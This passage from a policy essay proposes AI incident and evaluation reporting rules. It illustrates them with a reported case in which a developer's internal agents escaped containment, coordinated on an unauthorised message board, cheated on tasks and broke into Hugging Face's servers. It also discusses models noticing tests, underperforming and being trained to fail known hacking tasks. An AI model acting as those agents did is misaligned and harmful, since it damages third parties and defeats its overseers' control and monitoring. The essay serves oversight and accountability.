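A developer can also run new monitors on old records. OpenAI did this and found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This result may overstate how well the system works, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. More seriously, no such monitoring was running on those tests.

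Developers should state in each report who found the problem. If outsiders find a shrinking share of a developer's incidents, its own detection is probably improving. Hugging Face discovered the July attack on its systems, and outside researchers discovered the wiki, so OpenAI's own detection started at a low level.

For agents, the best denominator is probably the number of tasks or hours they worked with access to tools, counted separately for testing, internal use and customers. A denominator can also help investigators find causes. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700, since (93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47. This suggests giving agents a safe way to stop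 when they can't solve a task.

### What should trigger a report

Arnold and Llerena object that the current definitions require a company to know, before it reports, what the report is meant to reveal. They would instead require companies to report the information most likely to change people's understanding of the risks. That standard is a good guide for an agency writing detailed rules, but it is too vague for a duty that carries fines, so the triggers for reporting should be events that an engineer can recognise.

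| Trigger | Test | Example | Form of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A model contributes to a death, an injury, serious damage or a break-in to someone else's systems | The Hugging Face breach | Individual |
| Loss of containment | A model reaches a system, network or communication channel that its developer had closed to it, whether or not anything else happens | Internet access on 26 May | Individual |
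| Near miss | A model's conduct would be likely to cause harm if it happened again, but a safeguard, another person or luck prevented it | The UK test | Individual if it affected an outsider, otherwise in a quarterly log |

A loss-of-containment trigger can't replace the near-miss trigger, because it would miss cases like the UK test. The institute had given the model internet access in that test, so the model didn't escape from anything.

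The number of reports would not overwhelm officials, even though agents often test the limits of their environment. OpenAI has told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but officials can manage 80 short reports, and most minor events would go into the quarterly log. METR has proposed a similar split, in which companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

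Drafters also have to decide what the reports are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that earlier proposals have conflicting goals and designs. The individual reports would serve emergency officials, who need a few urgent reports, and the log would serve researchers, who need many small ones to look for patterns.

### Deadlines, and when the clock starts

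The EU's staged reports are a better model than California's single report with optional corrections, because first reports are usually incomplete. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the model mainly responsible as a pre-release model. A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and disclosed that its models had used four accounts on four other online services during the incident. The full timeline, going back to May, came out on 26 August.

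A law could set these stages:

1. A notice of a few lines within 24 hours if the harm is continuing or other people need to protect themselves, and within 72 hours otherwise.
2. The completed form within 30 days, with unknown items marked as unknown.
3. An update every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident.
4. A final report within 60 days of resolution.

The last two stages follow the EU's Code. Each version of the report should state its stage. The Commission's template has no clear field for this, as act legal points out.

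When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. If it starts when any employee or automated alert identifies the event, OpenAI's first notice would have been due around the end of May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If it starts when senior managers understand what happened, the notice would have been due after the attack was over. The earlier start gives staff a reason to pass warnings on, but it also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, so it has to come with a duty to monitor, as OpenAI has proposed.

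### Limits on using a report against the company

To encourage candour, lawmakers can restrict how prosecutors and regulators use a report. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the FDA's rules on devices contain a similar statement.

Other American systems offer more protection. Under a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, courts can't accept the reports themselves as evidence. NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme for aviation, and the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if a pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. The waiver excludes accidents and crimes.

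AI laws should bar prosecutors from using a company's incident report as evidence against it, but let them prove the same events with logs and witnesses. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, could still have brought his case under such a rule. A company that reports late, or leaves out something it knows, should lose this protection. Full immunity would be a mistake, because a reckless company could get it just by reporting promptly.

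### Who else should see the report

SB 53 lets Cal OES and the attorney general pass incident reports to other authorities, but only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries of risks from internal use. Arnold and Llerena think such limits make little sense, since those summaries are among the most likely sources of information about national security. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU if it has a confidentiality agreement with them.

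The July case suggests a simple use for sharing incident reports. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. An authority could have asked every frontier developer that day whether it was running hacking tests and had checked its agents. OpenAI's agents kept breaking into the company's internal systems until 19 July, so OpenAI might have stopped them three days earlier if asked.

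Authorities also need the power to investigate. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California and the EU have no rule requiring an independent investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI invited METR and Redwood, but asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded the warnings in May and June, which matter most for judging whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack. For serious incidents, the authority should choose the investigator and set the scope.

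The public needs less detail. OpenAI's page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* lists findings by month, but OpenAI decides what appears there. An authority could publish a short notice of each serious incident, naming the company and the model, once the developer has fixed any weakness that others could exploit. A yearly table could then show each developer's incidents by trigger, the exposure, and the share of incidents that outsiders found.

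### The form, filled in

California's form has only four items: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. The EU also asks for the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence, the response and the root cause. The form below combines these and adds exposure, discovery, earlier warnings and the conditions for restarting. The entries use information that OpenAI, METR and Redwood had made public by the end of August, with some figures as Axios reported them.

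| Field | First due | Entry for the July case |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of report | Notice | Completed form; corrects the statement of 21 July |
| Trigger | Notice | Loss of containment, then harm to another company |
| Models | Notice | Internal research model, never released; GPT-5.6 Sol, released |
| Is the harm continuing? | Notice | No sign that it is |
| Setting | Form | Internal hacking test, production safeguards off, no direct internet access |
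| First sign; first noticed by staff | Form | 12 May; late May |
| Attack; developer's alarm; source identified | Form | 10–12 July; 19 July; 20 July |
| Who found it | Form | Hugging Face, on its own systems; OpenAI's alarm concerned OpenAI's systems |
| People and companies affected | Form | Hugging Face: agents ran code on 41 production servers, fully controlled at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Four accounts on other services. No known injuries |
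| Damage inside the developer | Form | Agents could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys |
| Cost to others | Form | Unknown |
| Exposure | Form | About 1,200 agents used the message board on 7–13 July; total number of agents in the test unknown |
| Safeguards that failed or were missing | Form | Isolation failed; monitoring of the agents' reasoning was not running; staff warnings did not reach the right people |
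| Causes | Final report | Cheating learned in training, tasks with no known solution, unauthorised communication, agents adopting one another's goals |
| Changes made | Final report | Research model taken out of use; stricter isolation; monitoring required for tests of the most capable models |
| Conditions for restarting | Final report | Some work resumed under the new controls; the largest training run on hold until there is more evidence of alignment |
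| Independent investigation | Final report | METR and Redwood, 7–13 July only, scope set by OpenAI |

The entry on exposure is the most important gap. One in ten agents joined the message board if 12,000 took part in the test, but only one in a thousand did if 1.2 million took part. An official would draw very different conclusions from those two rates about how often to expect this behaviour from the next model.

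## Designing reports of model evaluations

Incident reports describe what has already gone wrong. To find dangers earlier, developers also run evaluations, in which a model attempts tasks such as breaking into a simulated network or fixing a failed virology experiment. They publish the results in system cards, which can also serve as the transparency reports that SB 53 requires. Bommasani and colleagues list testing before release among the areas where the public has too little information, but publishing more scores won't help much if readers can't tell what they mean.

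### Why the scores can't be compared

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so the average report was probably worse.

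All three developers used some form of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory experiments. OpenAI used a form in which the model picks one answer per question, and found no difference between o3 and its older model o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends requiring the model to identify every correct answer, and later tested both models that way.

| Form of the test | o1 | o3 |
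|---|---|---|
| Pick one answer | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all the correct answers | 35% | 44% |

The second form is much harder, because a model that judges each of five statements correctly 80% of the time, independently, will get all five right only 33% of the time. The easier form may have stopped distinguishing between good models. A reader of the o3 report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than its predecessor, though OpenAI could hardly have followed SecureBio's rules, which were published after the report came out.

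Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which shows progress but not how the model compares with a trained scientist. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. This comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder form of the virology test than Gemini did. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and published no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall or the ability to plan.

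The number of attempts a model gets can affect its score as much as the choice of questions. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and a 92% chance in fifty. Two developers who allow different numbers of attempts could therefore report very different scores for equally capable models. Scores also depend on whether the model could use tools such as a web browser, how long it could work, and whether the developer tested the released version or an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). Models may also detect that they are being tested, or perform below their ability, so developers need to report the test conditions and any signs of either problem.

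### What the Transparency Index found

The broadest comparison of AI companies' disclosures is a yearly index led by researchers at Stanford. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

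The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data (15% of the available points), usage data (25%) and training compute (26%). Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results with the model.

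The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the researchers made many indicators stricter, introduced 55 new ones and kept only nine unchanged. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the centre that runs the index, gives better evidence of a decline in transparency. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%. AI21 Labs also stopped disclosing its training compute, which it had published in 2024.

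The index is a poor guide to safety reporting because it gives a company as much credit for disclosing its water use as for disclosing its risk evaluations. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. But IBM said its model cost about $10 million to build, so the company had fewer valuable secrets to protect than the developers of the largest models.

### STREAM, field by field

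*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a more specific standard for tests of dangerous capabilities. It contains 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, drawn up after consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Most of the criteria would suit a cybersecurity test just as well.

| Group | What the developer should report | What could mislead readers without it |
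|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat (3 criteria) | The ability tested and the kind of attacker it might help; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer | A high score on a test that has little to do with real attacks |
| Construction and grading (9, of which 3 apply only to human graders and 3 only to AI graders) | Number of questions; answer format and any departure from the designer's method; who wrote and checked the answer key; who or what graded the answers, how, and with how much agreement | A change in the score that comes from the format or the grader |
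| Elicitation, meaning the effort to get the model's best performance (3) | Exact version tested; safeguards switched on and attempts to get round them; prompts, tools, attempts and limits on time or text | A low score that reflects a weak effort by the testers |
| Performance (3) | Average or best score; margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions | A difference between models that is only chance |
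| Comparison (5, of which 3 apply if people took the test and 2 if they didn't) | Who the people were, how they scored and what they had to work with; otherwise, why nobody took the test and what else the score can be compared with | A claim of "expert level" based on a few students |
| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and its evidence; what result would have disproved it; expected near-term progress; time allowed to study the results before release; notable disagreements | A confident conclusion that the tests don't support |

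A report gets one point for each criterion it fully meets, half a point for each where it meets only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. For the margin of error, for example, the minimum is a labelled interval, and full credit also requires the number of runs. The information must be in the report itself so that readers don't have to look through several papers to interpret one score.

Some criteria matter because results can be counterintuitive. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 did better on two tests with its safeguards than without them, though one would expect a model to be more dangerous without safeguards. A developer that tested only the version without safeguards would have underestimated the model it was about to release.

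If a detail could help an attacker, the developer may leave it out without losing credit, provided that an independent body has seen the detail and says so in the report.

When Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the three 2025 reports, they counted 16 of the 23 criteria that were met, fully or in part, by at least one report. OpenAI's best-documented test met only 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google's 5 of 19. The companies left out different things, so each could improve considerably by copying the others. But no report gave a sample question, described the elicitation fully or stated what result would have disproved its conclusion. The comparison is a little unfair because STREAM came out after the reports.

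STREAM scores only the reporting, so a full description of a bad test can get top marks. The total also gives every criterion equal weight, although a missing pass mark is far worse than a missing note on how the developer recruited its graders. Readers should look at which criteria a report misses more than at the total.

The standard also leaves developers some room to choose their conclusions after seeing the results. McCaslin and colleagues recommend setting the pass mark before the test, but a developer that sets it afterwards can still get full credit if it says so. And a full report on one test doesn't show how many other versions of the model the developer tested but left out of the report.

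### Choosing the best of 27

Companies have already selected AI scores in this way on a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many variants of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. It counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately in the month before releasing Llama 4.

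If all 27 variants were equally good, their scores would still differ, because each depends on a limited number of votes. The highest score would be, on average, about two standard errors above the true level, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in one score. Even with ten variants, the highest would average about one and a half standard errors too high.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the leaderboard itself by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other companies' models or variants ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. Chance could therefore easily produce a 17-point gap between identical models, and the best score among 27 variants would be about 22 points too high on average. The paper's own simulations give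 inconsistent figures for this bias, about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. The calculation from the standard error is safer, though it covers only variants of equal quality.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. That is a reason to check their account of the site's policies, but it doesn't affect the statistics. A fairer objection is that the variants differ, so a company that picks the highest-scoring one may be picking a better model. But it then has to release that variant and retest it to get an unbiased score. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

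In a test of dangerous abilities, a developer would want to report the lowest score. Suppose a model can solve 30% of a large pool of hacking tasks, and the developer considers it safe if it solves fewer than 25 out of 100. The model would wrongly pass a single test of 100 randomly chosen tasks about 11% of the time. If the developer tests 27 equally capable checkpoints, each on its own random set of tasks, there is a 96% chance that at least one will pass, and the lowest score will average about 21%. If every checkpoint attempts the same tasks, the scores vary less, so the lowest score understates the model's ability by less, but it still understates it.

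### Registering a test before running it

Trial registries address the same problem by requiring sponsors to name their main outcome in advance. This seems to work best when sponsors register on time. An AI developer could file an entry with the authority before each test that will affect a decision about a model. The entry would identify the exact model version, the tasks, the number of attempts, the pass mark and what the developer will do if the model reaches it. The authority's system would date the entry and keep every later revision.

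Whoever holds the tasks could submit a digital fingerprint of them without making them public. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the task file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector could later use it to confirm that the developer used the tasks it had registered.

The decision rule has to account for uncertainty. If a model solves 22 of 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so its true success rate could easily be above a 25% threshold. For dangerous abilities, the sensible rule is to compare the upper end of the range with the threshold. This also gives developers a reason to run larger tests, because smaller tests produce wider ranges, which are more likely to reach the threshold.

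A developer may have good reasons to change its plan. Suppose it registers a pass mark of 25%, the model scores 28%, and staff then argue that the mark should have been 35% because the tasks were too easy. They may be right, but anyone reading the history can see that they changed the mark after they knew the score, and can decide how much weight to give the argument.

Developers test models constantly during training, and if they published every run in full, readers would struggle to find the important ones. The entry should instead list every run of the registered test on any version of the model, and give the number and range of scores for similar tests. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish all scores permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Permanent publication suits safety tests too, but the limit doesn't, because developers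 should be free to test for danger as often as they like, provided they can't hide the results.

Registration would be easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug trial takes years and involves hundreds of patients, doctors and ethics committees, so a company can't secretly run it first and register it afterwards. An AI developer could run a test on Monday, register a pass mark on Tuesday that its model has already met, and run the test again on Wednesday. The best protection is for an outside tester to hold the tasks, so that the developer can't try them before it registers. For tests that have to stay inside the company, an inspector would need access to the logs that record when each test ran.

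### Reports at release and at regular intervals

California and the EU both tie the main report on a model to its release. This timing is useful because the report describes the model that customers are about to use, and because developers have a strong incentive to finish a report they need before they can lawfully release the model.

Making the report due at release encourages staff to rush the tests, and the public report may come long after the risk begins. If staff start using a new model on 10 January and the company releases it on 1 May, the model may be writing code and running experiments inside the company for 111 days without any public account of its abilities. If the company never releases the model, no release report is ever due, as was the case with the research model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

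Quarterly reports would cover such models and would be easy to enforce, since everyone knows the deadline. But their results can be out of date. If the length of the tasks a developer's best model can complete doubles every four months, a three-month-old result is about 40% below the current level. A developer that relies on quarterly tests therefore needs safeguards strong enough for a more capable model than the one it last tested.

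In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that a company report whenever its internal use of its models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They prefer a separate document to a chapter in the system card, because a system card may leave out work unconnected to the model being released. Their proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the model is also available to the public.

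| Category | What the developer would disclose | Main reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research and programming; their share of the computing power the company uses to run models internally | Rivals learn about research strategy and may speed up their own |
| Use | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; the share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Rivals learn how the company works; heavy reliance on AI may look bad |
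| Safeguards | Monitoring and other controls; how staff tried to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Attackers, or the models themselves, could use the details |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; which behaviour the company watches for and how it will respond | Weak procedures may embarrass the company |

The public would get a general version of the report, while regulators or trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details. If companies can't disclose everything at once, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the worrying behaviour a company monitors and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, its safeguards, and the share of training changes that humans review.

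The last item, the share of changes that experts review, is the easiest to turn into a comparable number, but it needs a careful definition. If experts review 900 small changes and let 100 large ones through unread, the company can report a review rate of 90%. A list of safeguards is also of little use unless the company states which activities they cover. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, didn't cover the tests that went wrong in July.

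Charnock and colleagues accept that reports on internal use are hard to verify, but think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could be used against them later. This seems too optimistic, because a damaging disclosure could delay a very profitable model and the penalties for misleading reports are small. Independent access to the models is a better check. The paper notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks.

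The law should require both kinds of report. The release report would give the registered test results for the version on sale, and the quarterly report would cover internal use and any tests completed since the last one. To save work, Charnock and colleagues would let a company mostly reaffirm its previous report if the risk hasn't changed, though it should still list new sensitive uses. Registration would also reduce the rush before a release, because the developer would have to settle the plan weeks earlier.

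### Objections to registered tests

Tests change too quickly for a law to prescribe them, but a registry can require every developer to fill in the same fields while letting each developer choose its tests. When a developer replaces a test, it should run both the old and new tests on at least one model so that readers can see how the scores relate.

Detailed reports could also help people misuse a model. An account of which prompts got past the safeguards would help an attacker, and a full answer to a question about biological weapons could be dangerous by itself. But most fields, such as the number of tasks, the margin of error and the test's funder, carry no such risk. For the fields that do, STREAM's combination of redaction and outside confirmation is reasonable, provided that the outside body has read the withheld material itself.

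The most serious objection is that developers will train their models to do well on any test that stays the same. In a small experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. In a safety test, a developer could train a model to fail the known hacking tasks while it remained good at hacking in general, which would lower its score without making it less dangerous.

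Keeping the tasks secret helps, but they can still leak, and a company that sees the same tasks with every model will learn what they are like. An outside tester should therefore draw each test from a large pool of tasks and regularly replace part of the pool. Keeping a few tasks unchanged can make results comparable from year to year. Developers should also report any overlap between their training data and the test, which no company in the Transparency Index did adequately.

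McCaslin and colleagues found, when they wrote sample answers, that many of their criteria needed only a few sentences. Running larger tests and paying outsiders costs much more, so the full procedure should apply only to tests that decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards or is safe to release. A registry would also make gaps easier to prove. The Midas Project had to compare several documents to show that OpenAI's system cards lacked the risk tiers the company had promised, whereas a registry would have displayed an empty field.

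### A registry entry, filled in

The entry below is for an invented test of whether a model can break into a company's network. The model scores 26%, below the pass mark of 30%, but the developer has to treat it as dangerous because the upper end of the range is 35%. If the model had the same score on roughly 500 tasks, the upper end would have been about 30%.

| Field | Filed before the test | Added afterwards |
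|---|---|---|
| Model | Model X, checkpoint of 1 March 2027, with a fingerprint of its weights | The developer released the same weights on 20 April |
| Ability and threat | Breaking into a small company's network on behalf of someone without hacking skills | No change |
| Sample | 120 simulated networks, drawn at random from a pool of 400 that the developer has never seen | 114 counted |
| Measure | Share of networks from which the model retrieves a hidden file at least once in five attempts | 30 of 114, or 26%; on the first attempt alone, 16 of 114, or 14% |
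| Interval | 95% | 19% to 35% |
| Pass mark and decision rule | If the upper end of the interval is 30% or more, no release without cyber safeguards, and no publication of the weights | The rule applied, and the developer followed it |
| Elicitation budget | Up to 4 million tokens per attempt; a terminal and common hacking tools; no internet; 200 staff hours to improve prompts on 30 separate practice tasks | As planned; 12% of attempts reached the token limit, so the score may be somewhat low |
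| Safeguards | Off in the main run, on in a second run | With safeguards on, 3 of 114, or 3% |
| Human comparison | Ten professional security testers, five networks each, one working day per network | They broke into 21 of 50, or 42% |
| Signs that the model noticed the test | Two readers check 100 randomly chosen transcripts | The model mentioned a possible test in 7 |
| Who ran it | An outside laboratory chosen by the authority | No change |
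| Who paid | The developer, through a fund that the authority runs, with the fee fixed in advance | No change |
| Other runs | No other run of this test planned | None took place; on the developer's own hacking test, 11 earlier checkpoints scored between 9% and 24% |
| Deviations from the plan | | A server failure spoiled six tasks, which the laboratory excluded before it calculated the score; counting all six as failures gives 25% (18% to 33%) and the same decision |
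| Disagreements | | One of three reviewers thought the networks were easier to enter than real ones |
| History | Version 1, 3 March; version 2, 8 March, raised the token limit from 2 million after practice attempts ran out | Version 3, 24 March, added the results; the test ran from 10 to 14 March |
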